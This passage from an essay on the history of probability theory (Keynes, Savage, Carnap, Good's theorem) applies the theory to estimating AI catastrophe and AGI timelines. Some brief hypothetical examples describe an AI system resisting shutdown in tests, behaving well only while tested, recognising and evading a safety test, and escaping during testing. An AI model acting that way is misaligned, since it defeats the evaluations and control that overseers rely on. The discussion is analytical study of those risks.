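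The change came through decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility, but they assumed the probabilities were already known. In most business and political decisions, nobody knows them. Savage's theorem extended the result to these decisions by deriving the probabilities from the person's own preferences. Keynes had thought that expected utility did not apply where probabilities had no precise numbers, and Zappia points out that Keynes never specified another rule for such cases. A Keynesian official deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology might learn only that the risk had no numerical value, whereas an official following Savage would always have a number to multiply by the disutility of a disaster.

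De Finetti's idea of exchangeability made personalism useful to statisticians. Someone regards a series of coin tosses as exchangeable if the order of heads and tails doesn't affect the probability she gives to a sequence. De Finetti proved that if this holds however long the series becomes, her credences are the same as if she thought the coin had a fixed but unknown long-run frequency of heads and had a prior over its possible values. She can therefore learn about the next toss from past frequencies without believing that the coin has a physical chance of landing heads. Galavotti argues in *The notion of subjective probability* that subjectivism gained credibility among statisticians only after exchangeability had connected degrees of belief with frequencies.

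Personalists also avoided Ramsey's main complaint against Keynes, since a person can be 20% confident of something without perceiving any relation between it and her evidence. By the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) could describe the book's first half as an introduction to "the personalistic tradition". But the advantages of personal probability leave open whether evidence ever supports a claim to an objective degree, and economists could use personal probabilities without settling that question.

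They also lost the weight of evidence, which Keynes had considered important. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 50 red and 50 black balls, and another containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No coherent credences fit both preferences, because red and black in the second urn would each have to be less than 50% probable. Keynes could say that the evidence about the first urn has more weight. In Savage's theory the two bets can differ only in the probability of winning, so he had to call these preferences mistaken.

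### When opinions converge

An obvious objection to personalism is that it lets people start from any coherent priors. Personalists reply that evidence can bring people's opinions together even if their priors are far apart. In a talk on subjective probability and statistical practice, Savage said that inference includes explaining how people often come to hold "practically identical opinions in the light of evidence". Convergence theorems state conditions under which this will happen.

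Suppose Ana and Ben are watching someone toss a bent coin. Each has a Beta(a, b) prior over the coin's long-run frequency of heads. Its mean, a/(a + b), is also the person's credence that the next toss will land heads. After h heads and t tails, the mean becomes (a + h)/(a + b + h + t). Ana starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all frequencies alike and has a mean of 0.50. Ben starts with Beta(20, 2), which has a mean of 0.91. He is as confident as Ana would be after seeing 19 heads and one tail. The coin then lands heads in 70% of tosses.

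| Tosses | Heads | Ana's mean | Ben's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.844 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.705 |

The same thing can happen with a single hypothesis H and its negation. If the pieces of evidence are independent given each of these, the odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios

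If a hypothesis H is true, and the evidence has a different probability under H than under not-H, the log likelihood ratio in favor of H is positive on average. With enough independent evidence of the same kind, the sum of these log ratios almost certainly exceeds any finite difference between two people's prior log odds. Researchers who begin at 2% and 50% are still far apart after one finding that is three times as probable if H is true than if it is false. Ten independent findings of that kind bring them to about 99.92% and 99.998%, less than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

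For this to work, everyone must give the true hypothesis a prior above zero. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the record of a discussion that included Savage's talk, one speaker objects to using a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for the bias of a coin. One alternative he suggests is a uniform prior over a rather narrow range. If Ben had chosen the range from 0.45 to 0.55 and given every other value a prior of zero, no number of heads could have moved his estimate above 0.55.

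Ana and Ben must also agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. If Ben believed that the person calling out the results was swapping heads and tails, 700 reported heads would lower his estimate to 0.31, while Ana's would still rise to 0.70. The evidence must also discriminate between the hypotheses. If they disagree about whether the coin favours heads because of its shape or its weight, and both explanations predict 70% heads, every toss has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the tosses will never bring them closer to agreement.

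Even when these conditions hold, the theorems don't guarantee agreement by any particular time. With a prior of Beta(2000, 200), Ben would also have started at 0.91, but after 1,000 tosses he would still be at 0.84. However much evidence there is, some coherent prior will leave a person far from everyone else. Convergence is therefore a good reply to the charge that anything goes in the long run, but a weak one when people have to act soon. It is also doubtful that evidence about AI meets the conditions.

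### What a personalist cannot criticise

Suppose two people agree that all the evidence so far is ten times as probable if an AI catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. If one started with a prior of one in a million and the other with 99%, their p(doom)s are now about 0.001% and 99.9%. Both are coherent, and neither has ignored any evidence. Most people would say that at least one of them has badly misjudged what the evidence supports. A pure personalist cannot say this, because the whole difference comes from their initial priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherence to consistency among ordinary beliefs. A consistent set of beliefs can still be false, but extreme subjectivists have no standard like truth that a coherent set of credences could fail to meet.

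The personalist can reply that a critic who says the evidence does not support 99.9% can only mean that she would be less confident on the same evidence. On this view, if she appeals to a neutral initial prior, she has still chosen that prior herself. De Finetti insisted that abstaining from subjective opinions does not increase objectivity.

This reply is consistent, but it does not easily account for people's doubts about their own credences. Ramsey admitted that after guessing how confident he would be, he might add that he was "only a fool" and ask what a wise man would think. Someone with a p(doom) of 99.9% can likewise wonder whether her evidence justifies it. A pure personalist can describe her as wondering whether she would change her mind after more thought, or whether people she admires would agree. But she might be sure of both answers and still ask whether she and the people she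 admires are all too confident.

Ramsey went beyond coherence. He thought one could judge the habits by which people form opinions, and gave the example of a man who infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. For Ramsey, the man's best degree of confidence is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this standard, a forecaster has a bad habit if only half of her 90% predictions come true. There is no such proportion for AI catastrophes. One could check her record on other questions about AI, but a good record would not show that her initial prior for catastrophe was reasonable.

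## Carnap's inductive logic and the choice among confirmation functions, 1945 to 1971

Personalists left the choice of initial prior to each person. Rudolf Carnap, a German-American philosopher, wanted to derive it from logic, and worked on the problem from 1942 until his death in 1970. Like Keynes, he held that evidence e supports a hypothesis h to a degree that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Keynes had relied on people to perceive this degree, but Carnap set out to define it so that anyone could calculate it from the definition.

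Carnap called one concept of probability "degree of confirmation" and held that it depends only on what the hypothesis h and the evidence e mean. He distinguished it from relative frequency in a long series, and thought that confusing the two had caused many futile disputes. He offered his confirmation function c(h, e) as an "explication" of degree of confirmation, his word for replacing a vague concept with an exact one.

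### Three individuals and one property

Suppose a simple language has names for three AI systems, a, b and c, and one predicate, F, which means "resists being switched off". Carnap called the most detailed statements in such a language state descriptions. Each one specifies whether each system is F. There are eight, from "Fa and Fb and Fc" to "not-Fa and not-Fb and not-Fc".

A measure m gives every state description a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight of any other sentence is the sum of the weights of the state descriptions in which it is true. Carnap then defined

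c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

This is the usual ratio for a conditional probability, so the choice of m settles everything else.

The simplest choice is to give each state description a weight of 1/8. Fa is true in four of them, and Fa and Fc are both true in two. The probability that the third system resists, given that the first one did, is therefore

c(Fc, Fa) = (2/8) / (4/8) = 1/2

The c before the bracket is the confirmation function, and the c inside it names the third system. Fc already had a probability of 1/2 before anyone observed system a. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the same holds for any number of individuals. If a thousand systems had all resisted, the probability that the next one would resist would still be 1/2, so nobody using this measure could learn from experience.

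Carnap avoided the problem by dividing the weight in two stages. A structure description specifies how many individuals have the property, but not which ones. His measure m* gives each structure description the same weight, here 1/4, and then divides that weight equally among the state descriptions that fit it.

| Structure description | Number of state descriptions | Weight of each, equal weights | Weight of each, m* |
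|---|---|---|---|
| All three are F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two are F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One is F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| None is F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Fa now has a weight of 1/4 + 2/12 + 1/12, or 1/2, and "Fa and Fc" has a weight of 1/4 + 1/12, or 1/3. The confirmation function that comes from m*, which Carnap called c*, gives

c*(Fc, Fa) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

If the second system also resists, the probability for the third rises to 3/4. Learning is possible because m* gives extra weight to worlds in which the individuals are alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap presented this as a replacement for the metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

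Carnap's case for m* relied partly on symmetry, the requirement that swapping the names of individuals not change a probability. If the evidence is only about system a, there is no logical reason to expect system b to resist more than system c. But equal weights on the eight state descriptions also satisfy symmetry, so symmetry alone cannot justify learning from evidence. Carnap had to add the equal division of probability among structure descriptions, which he chose because it was simple.

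### How fast to learn

In 1952 Carnap published a whole continuum of confirmation functions. Suppose that every individual belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and that s_j of the first s individuals belonged to kind j. The probability that the next individual belongs to kind j is then

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The parameter λ works like a number of imaginary observations, spread equally over the k kinds, that come before the real ones. The formula is also a weighted average of the observed frequency and the initial probability 1/k:

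[s / (s + λ)] × (s_j / s) + [λ / (s + λ)] × (1/k)

If λ is 0, the probability equals the observed frequency, so a single black raven makes it certain that the next raven will be black. Carnap rejected that value for small samples. The larger λ is, the more slowly the probability moves away from 1/k. In the limit as λ approaches infinity, the probability stays at 1/k whatever is observed, as it does when all state descriptions have equal weight.

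With two kinds and λ = 2, the formula becomes (s_j + 1)/(s + 2). If all s individuals so far had the property, the probability that the next one has it is (s + 1)/(s + 2), which is 2/3 after one observation. This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The rule agrees with c* when the language has a single predicate.

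Laplace had derived the rule by treating all values of an unknown chance, from 0 to 1, as equally probable. Ana did the same in the earlier bent-coin example, so her estimates followed his rule. Keynes thought the derivation contradicted itself, because it starts from an unknown probability but then gives the event a probability of 1/2 before any observations. Carnap's distinction between the two kinds of probability removes the contradiction. The unknown quantity is a physical chance or long-run frequency, and 1/2 is the probability of the event relative to no evidence.

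### Seventy years without a catastrophe

People usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If we treat each of the 70 years since then as an individual, and "contains an AI catastrophe" as the property, then s = 70 and s_j = 0. Carnap's formula gives these probabilities of a catastrophe in the next year:

| λ | Kinds of year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
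| 2 | 2 | 1/72 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 10/90 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2/72 | 0.3% |

Every row uses the same record of 70 years without a catastrophe. Raising λ from 2 to 20 gives that record less weight, so the probability stays closer to its initial value of 1/2. The last row divides the years without a catastrophe into nine kinds, perhaps by how much progress researchers made. This lowers the initial probability of a catastrophe from 1/2 to 1/10, although the new distinctions have nothing to do with catastrophe.

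These figures are not estimates of the risk, because the formula depends on symmetry between years and the years are not alike. The computers of 1957 could not have caused a catastrophe, so the absence of one that year is very little evidence about 2027. Anyone who knows this will give "catastrophe in 1957 but not in 2027" a much lower probability than "catastrophe in 2027 but not in 1957", whereas symmetry requires the two to be equal. Carnap required symmetry only where the individuals have the same logical nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that symmetry would be implausible for objects whose distinctive properties are already known.

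### Davidson's priors for AI timelines

In a well-known report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used the same mathematics to forecast a different event, the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how much work was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what probability of AGI by the end of 2036 would be reasonable for that person.

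Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial and 64 failures, gives about 20%. Davidson rejected this answer because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which implies a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

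He therefore let the user choose the first-trial probability, along with the starting date, the definition of a trial and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson's central choice was a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. This is equivalent to 300 imaginary observations, one of them a success, or to Carnap's formula with λ = 300 and an initial probability of 1/300 instead of 1/k. The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. A forecaster who gives a much lower probability must have expected from the start that AGI would probably take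 hundreds or thousands of years.

He chose 1/300 after looking at several sets of comparable developments. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and the 11 examples he listed took a median of 75 years. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought that values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 were plausible.

His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he used calendar years as trials. It rose to 8% when he measured trials by the growth in researchers' total working years, and to 15% when he measured them by the growth in computing power for the largest systems, since he expected both to increase quickly. He then averaged the versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He set the weights by intuition and said that others using the framework would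 get different results. These figures are for the arrival of AGI, so a p(doom) would also require a probability that AGI leads to catastrophe.

Readers have since questioned the basic set-up. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, calls the prior "useless" and objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later trials. That is too strong. Davidson had conceded that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, and argued that the model can drop the trials and simply be a probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take. But someone still has to choose that distribution. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post of the introduction, suggested starting from people instead of years. If the number of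 people interested in the timing of AI grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will live within one doubling of that date, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI fairly soon.

If nobody has built AGI in Davidson's sense by the end of 2026, six more years of failure will lower the yearly chance in the calendar-year version only from 1/364 to 1/370. AI systems have become far more capable since 2021, but the framework leaves out evidence about how close they are to AGI. Davidson deliberately left it out because he wanted a prior that people could then update on such evidence. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the probability for the next few years, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but the same kind of evidence may now raise it.

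### Why no single function stood out

Davidson could choose his inputs by judgement because he was describing reasonable degrees of belief. Carnap needed more than judgement, since a logical probability is supposed to follow from the evidence and the hypothesis alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any particular value of λ is arbitrary, which undermines the claim that the resulting probabilities are logical. Carnap's position in 1952 did little to answer this objection. He compared an inductive method to a tool, which a person may change "just as he changes a saw or an automobile" if it does not work well. But choosing a method because it has worked well assumes that it will go on doing so, which is itself an inductive inference. He also showed that no method is better than another in every possible world, since for any two methods, the first does better in bets in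 some state descriptions and the second does better in others.

Another objection is that every function in the continuum with a positive λ gives a probability of zero to any universal law that covers endlessly many cases, including the laws of physics. With λ = 2 and two kinds, after 70 years without a catastrophe, the probability that the next n years will also pass without one is 71/(71 + n). This is exactly 1/2 for the next 71 years and approaches zero as n grows. In an endless future, "AI never causes a catastrophe" therefore has a probability of zero, however long the record without one, and an eventual catastrophe is certain. Carnap answered that when people call a law well supported, they may only mean that its next instance will very probably conform to it. Later philosophers, including Jaakko Hintikka, found functions that give laws a positive probability. Davidson's 10% weight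 on AGI being impossible has a similar effect, because it keeps some probability on an unbroken series of failures.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a harder problem in 1955. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before some time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Suppose emeralds can only be green or blue, and we have examined one before t and found it green. In a language with the predicate "green", c* gives a probability of 2/3 that an emerald we first examine after t is green. But the emerald we examined is also grue, so in a language with the predicate "grue", c* gives a probability of 2/3 that the later emerald is grue, which means it is blue. The probability that it is green is therefore 2/3 or 1/3, depending on which predicate is basic in the language.

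A property like grue matters for AI safety because a system that behaves well only during tests would pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Carnap answered Goodman by requiring each basic property to belong to a single "modality", such as colour or shape. This rules out grue, which combines colour with time, and he would presumably have excluded "behaves well only during tests" for the same reason. The restriction decides which hypothesis gets more support from successful tests, and many safety researchers would want an argument for it.

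Michael Titelbaum later proved a more general version of Goodman's result. Roughly, a relation of support that treats all properties alike and does not depend on the choice of language cannot favour one hypothesis over another when deductive logic leaves both open. Anyone who wants evidence to favour "green" over "grue" must therefore treat some properties as special before looking at the evidence.

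Adding a word that appears in neither the evidence nor the hypothesis can also change the probability that c* gives the hypothesis. In a language whose only predicate is "hot", one hot object gives the next object a probability of 2/3 of being hot. If we add the predicate "bright", there are four kinds of object, two of them hot, and the probability falls to (1 + 2)/(1 + 4), or 3/5. Adding "hard" as well lowers it to 5/9. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientific progress often brings new predicates, so new discoveries could overturn the theory of confirmation that people were using to judge scientific hypotheses. Solomonoff's theory depends in a similar way on the choice of programming language.

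Carnap changed his system in response. By 1963 he required c(h, e) to stay the same when someone adds a new family of properties to the language, which solves the problem with "bright" and "hard". But someone still has to choose the language's basic properties, and he came to regard that choice as a practical one.

In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticised the attempt to find a single function that would work for every hypothesis. He proved that for any computable function of Carnap's general type, there is a computable pattern in an infinite series that someone using the function would never come to accept, even if every observation fitted it. Carnap took up Putnam's suggestion that which hypotheses scientists should accept may depend on which ones somebody has proposed.

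### Carnap's last papers and their defenders

Carnap's final system appeared after his death, in two parts, in 1971 and 1980. It has a second parameter, γ, which replaces 1/k as the initial probability of each kind:

(s_i + λγ_i) / (s + λ)

Carnap proposed to set γ by geometry. If red takes up one twentieth of the space of possible colours, the initial probability that a thing is red is 1/20. In the catastrophe example, dividing the quiet years into nine kinds would then no longer change the initial probability of a catastrophe. But we would need a space of possible years of AI research and a way to measure how much of it is catastrophic, and no one knows how to construct such a space.

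In 1950 Carnap had hoped to narrow down the possible functions and finally select one, but over the next two decades he kept enlarging the set that he regarded as adequate. These papers are often described as a retreat, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the project of finding a single correct inductive logic fails. Carnap's former student Richard Jeffrey, whose rule for uncertain evidence came up earlier, fully adopted personalism. Carnap himself retreated less than this may suggest. Even in 1950 he had said that c* was not necessarily the best possible function. In the part published in 1971 he still required symmetry of any function that represents credibility, the support for a claim before any evidence about particular individuals, while allowing that a person's actual credences may rationally break it.

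Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, defends Carnap's final system against most of the usual objections. He argues that λ is not arbitrary, because the function is meant to match the ordinary concept of inductive probability as closely as possible. Carnap had tried different values on a range of examples and concluded that λ should be 1 or 2. Maher favors λ = 2 when there are two kinds and each has an initial probability of 1/2, because he finds it natural to treat all values of the unknown physical chance as equally probable, which leads to the rule of succession.

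The weak point is the word "natural", since indifference over a continuous quantity caused the trouble in the cube factory. Statisticians also use another standard prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1 and corresponds to λ = 1. After 70 years without a catastrophe, it gives a probability of 0.7% for one in the next year, half of Laplace's 1.4%. The ordinary concept of probability is surely too vague to determine which prior is right.

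Maher also replies that the function would be logical even if λ were arbitrary, because its values follow from its definition and not from contingent facts. This is true, but it is also true of the function on which past observations never change the probabilities of future ones. Someone who wants to know how strongly the evidence supports an AI catastrophe needs a reason to choose one definition over another. Maher's reason is that the function should agree with people's judgements about inductive probability, but Ramsey had doubted that such judgements agree with one another.

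He accepts that Carnap's functions apply only to very simple subjects, without relations, continuous quantities or rich background evidence. He thinks later statistical models have overcome these limits in many realistic cases, but he also says that many inductive probabilities have no numerical value, such as the probability that humans evolved in Africa, given what he knows. Carnap required e to be a person's total evidence. The probability of an AI catastrophe, given everything a well-informed person knows, seems at least as unlikely to have a numerical value.

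In a 2006 assessment of Carnap's programme, Branden Fitelson gave inductive logic a more modest task: determining how strongly evidence e supports a hypothesis h relative to a probability function that someone has already specified. Logic does not have to choose the function. Eagle, who acknowledges Fitelson's influence in *Probability and Inductive Logic* (2023), regards choosing and justifying a starting point as the most significant obstacle for accounts of this kind. If Fitelson is right, two researchers with the same evidence but different functions could both calculate correctly and put the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% and 50%.

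## The requirement of total evidence, 1947 to 1967

Even if everyone agreed on one confirmation function, they would still have to decide which evidence to put into it. The function gives a value c(h, e) whether e is everything a person knows or one fact she picked out, and logic alone does not determine which value should guide her beliefs.

Picking the wrong body of evidence can be a serious mistake. Suppose a company tests 20 times whether an AI system obeys a command to shut down, and the system obeys 12 times and resists 8. Relative to all 20 tests, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 13/22, or 59%, that it will obey next time. Relative to the 12 successes alone, the rule gives 13/14, or 93%. Both calculations are correct and use only true reports, but anyone who relied on the second figure would trust the system far too much.

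### Carnap's requirement

Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, required anyone who applies inductive logic to take all her evidence as e. The company must therefore use 59%. A customer who has seen only the 12 successes may not be entitled to use 93% either. If she knows that companies tend to publish their best results, that is part of her evidence too.

People often call something probable without mentioning any evidence. Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, took them to mean that it is probable given all the relevant information available to them. A juror who says that the defendant is very probably innocent relies on what she heard at the trial and what she knows about people in general.

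According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap assigned the requirement to the methodology of induction, not to inductive logic. Similarly, arithmetic gives the sum of any list of prices, but the rule that a bill should include everything the customer bought is not a theorem of arithmetic.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, was suspicious of the requirement of total evidence because it has no counterpart in deductive logic. He discussed a man called Jones, who is between 50 and 60 years old and also between 55 and 65. Taken separately, these facts give different probabilities that Jones will live another 15 years. Carnap's solution is to combine them and use the evidence that Jones is between 55 and 60. Deductive logic does not require this step, because a valid argument stays valid whatever premises one adds. Further evidence can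 weaken or reverse inductive support, so induction might need an extra rule.

Suppes, a personalist, thought that personalists did not need the rule. If a woman is certain that Jones is between 55 and 60, coherence already requires that her credence in his survival equal her credence in his survival given that he is in that age range. But coherence covers only the evidence she has taken in. A manager who does not read the reports of the eight failed shutdown tests can still have coherent credences.

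### Ayer's challenge

In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone who holds a logical theory of probability should prefer the figure based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts Ayer's example of a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others about the race. Everyone would rather bet using the fuller evidence. But on the logical theory both probability statements are equally true because of what they mean. It is just as hard to see why anyone who already has a correct probability should bother gathering more evidence.

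More evidence does not always bring a probability closer to the truth. In the office theft described earlier, the recording of a left-handed thief raised the probability of the bookkeeper's guilt from 1/10 to 1/3, although he was innocent. A defender of Carnap's requirement can claim at most that more evidence helps on average.

Broad had raised the problem before the First World War, and Keynes called it "highly perplexing" in 1921. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published an answer in 1931, which Torsell illustrates with a bag of red and blue coins. The red coins land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 30%. If 40% of the coins are red, someone who cannot see the colours should give heads a probability of 1/2 and will win about half of her bets. Someone who can see them will bet on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and can expect to win 74% of her bets.

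### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good gave a more general answer, using Savage's decision theory. Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch an AI system. Launching is worth +10 if the system is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, and not launching is worth 0. If the system has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, launching has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so the company should not launch.

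Suppose the company can first run a free test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The probability that the test will not flag the system is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.74. If the test does not flag it, the probability of danger falls to 0.02/0.74, about 2.7%, and launching has an expected utility of about 8.4. If the test does flag it, the probability of danger rises to 0.18/0.26, about 69%, and the company should not launch. The expected utility of testing first is therefore 0.74 × 8.4, or about 6.2.

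The table divides the expected utility of each policy between the two possible results.

| Policy | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always launch | −8.2 | +6.2 | −2 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch only if not flagged | 0 | +6.2 | +6.2 |

Without the test, the company has to make the same choice in both columns. With the test, it can make the better choice in each. It could still make the same choice in both, so the test cannot lower its expected utility. Good's proof generalises this to any number of acts and results. If f(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from result k, then

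Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected utility of learning the result and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal if the same act is best whatever the result. For example, a test that flagged 20% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones would be worth nothing to this company, because it should not launch even if the test did not flag its system.

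The theorem gives a reason to gather evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement concerns evidence a person already has. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, so the theorem implies that the person should consult it if doing so takes almost no effort.

Savage had already proved a version of Good's result in 1954, and Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986.

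### When free evidence can do harm

The theorem depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the evidence is free. The company, for example, should not pay more than 6.2 for its test. Taroni and his co-authors apply Carnap's requirement to forensic evidence and likewise state it "subject to cost".

Another assumption is that the test leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need to light it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Testing a dangerous AI system would violate this assumption if the system could escape during the test.

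The person must be certain that she will condition on the result and then choose the best act. Suppose the managers know that, once they have paid for a test, they will find a reason to launch no matter what it shows. Testing then has an expected utility of −2, and cancelling the launch now would be better.

Good's theorem also relies on Savage's separation of acts from states of the world. It fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news that one had done it would be. Evidential theories of probability do not depend on this theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms lets her look inside for free before she chooses. An evidential decision theorist knows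 that after looking she would take both, whatever she saw. Looking would therefore be evidence that the box is empty, so she refuses to look.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian defence, which is that apparent exceptions involve an overlooked loss from gathering the evidence. This explains the match example well but is less convincing for Newcomb's problem, where looking in the box does not change its contents.

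Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees an improvement only as judged by the person's own probabilities. Suppose dangerous systems can recognise the company's test, so the test flags only 10% of them. If the company still believes it flags 90%, it will launch whenever the test flags nothing. If one system in five is dangerous, the company will average −1.8, which is worse than never launching.

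### A practical answer to a logical question

Good's theorem gives people a reason to use their evidence if they want better outcomes. Carnap's inductive logic contains statements and degrees of support but no outcomes or choices, so this reason comes from outside the logic. Hosiasson admitted the same of her own answer, which she said counted as epistemological "only from a pragmatistic point of view". Good thought the main value of his note might be in connecting Carnap's requirement to rational choice, a connection he said Ayer and the others at the conference had overlooked.

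Carnap could accept this, since he had never claimed the requirement was a truth of logic and also thought that rational people maximise estimated utility. The answer is less satisfying for someone who has no decision to make and only wants to know how probable an AI catastrophe is. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, builds on Good's proof to argue that using all one's evidence is best for purely epistemic purposes.

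One such argument replaces utility with accuracy. The error of a credence can be defined as the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the system is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Before the test, a credence of 0.2 has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. After the test, the expected error is about 0.075. But this argument assumes that accuracy is worth having, which is also not a premise of inductive logic.

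### What a person's total evidence is

Carnap's requirement also needs an account of what evidence a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carnap's e as the strongest proposition of which the person is certain. This seems too broad, because if someone is irrationally certain that AI systems will always obey their developers, that claim becomes part of her evidence and gives an AI takeover a probability near zero. Williamson later counted only what a person knows as evidence, which excludes false certainties.

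The definition may also count too little as evidence. Ramsey had objected to Keynes that a person who thinks she remembers something, but is not sure, has some reason to believe it, although she cannot deduce it from anything she knows for certain. Richard Jeffrey developed the objection. If experience never makes anything certain, a person may be certain only of tautologies, such as "it is raining or it is not". The probability of AI catastrophe relative to a tautology is its initial prior, so someone who followed Carnap's requirement strictly would ignore everything she had observed.

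Someone may get good evidence from an experience and be unable to put it into words. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, uses an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone is about to play a recording of Shakespeare that she knows is read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and her credence in each is about 0.5. After hearing the voice, she is about 90% confident that it is Gielgud's. Definite features of the sound justify this change, but she cannot describe them and would not recognise a correct description from someone else, so there is no sentence e to put into c(h, e).

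Jeffrey's rule, from the earlier example of the cloth seen by candlelight, handles her change of mind without such a sentence. The rule is correct only if hearing the voice did not change her conditional credences, such as her credence that the reader loved Vivien Leigh given that he is Olivier.

Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extended Good's theorem to learning of this kind. Suppose an engineer at the company plans to read a system's transcripts. She thinks there is a 0.2 probability that she will end up 60% confident that the system is dangerous, and a 0.8 probability that she will end up 10% confident. Her expected later credence is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, which must equal her present credence if she trusts the way she will change her mind. She would not launch at 60%, but at 10% launching has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.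 Reading the transcripts therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, even if she can never say what convinced her.

For an evidential theory, Jeffrey's rule is weak because it starts from the new credence and does not determine whether the experience justified it. If another engineer reads the same transcripts and becomes 95% confident that the system is dangerous, the rule applies equally well to him. Skyrms shows that one can treat such a person as if he had learned a proposition about his own new credences and conditioned on it. But this makes his evidence a fact about his own opinion, when evidential theories were supposed to judge opinions by the evidence for them.

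Suppes thought such evidence was common. People forecast the weather without listing their evidence, and someone who knows Jones personally might be unable to list everything that bears on how long he will live. An expert on AI may be in the same position when she gives a p(doom) based on years of reading and conversation.

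## Kyburg's evidential probability and the choice of reference class, from 1961

Someone who accepts Carnap's requirement of total evidence still needs a way to combine statistics about different groups. In an example from Peden, a person knows that 90% of swans are white, that 10% of the animals in a certain zoo are white, and that a particular animal is a swan in that zoo. Neither figure is obviously the probability that this swan is white. Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome usually differs between them. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the reference class problem, which John Venn had already discussed in 1866.

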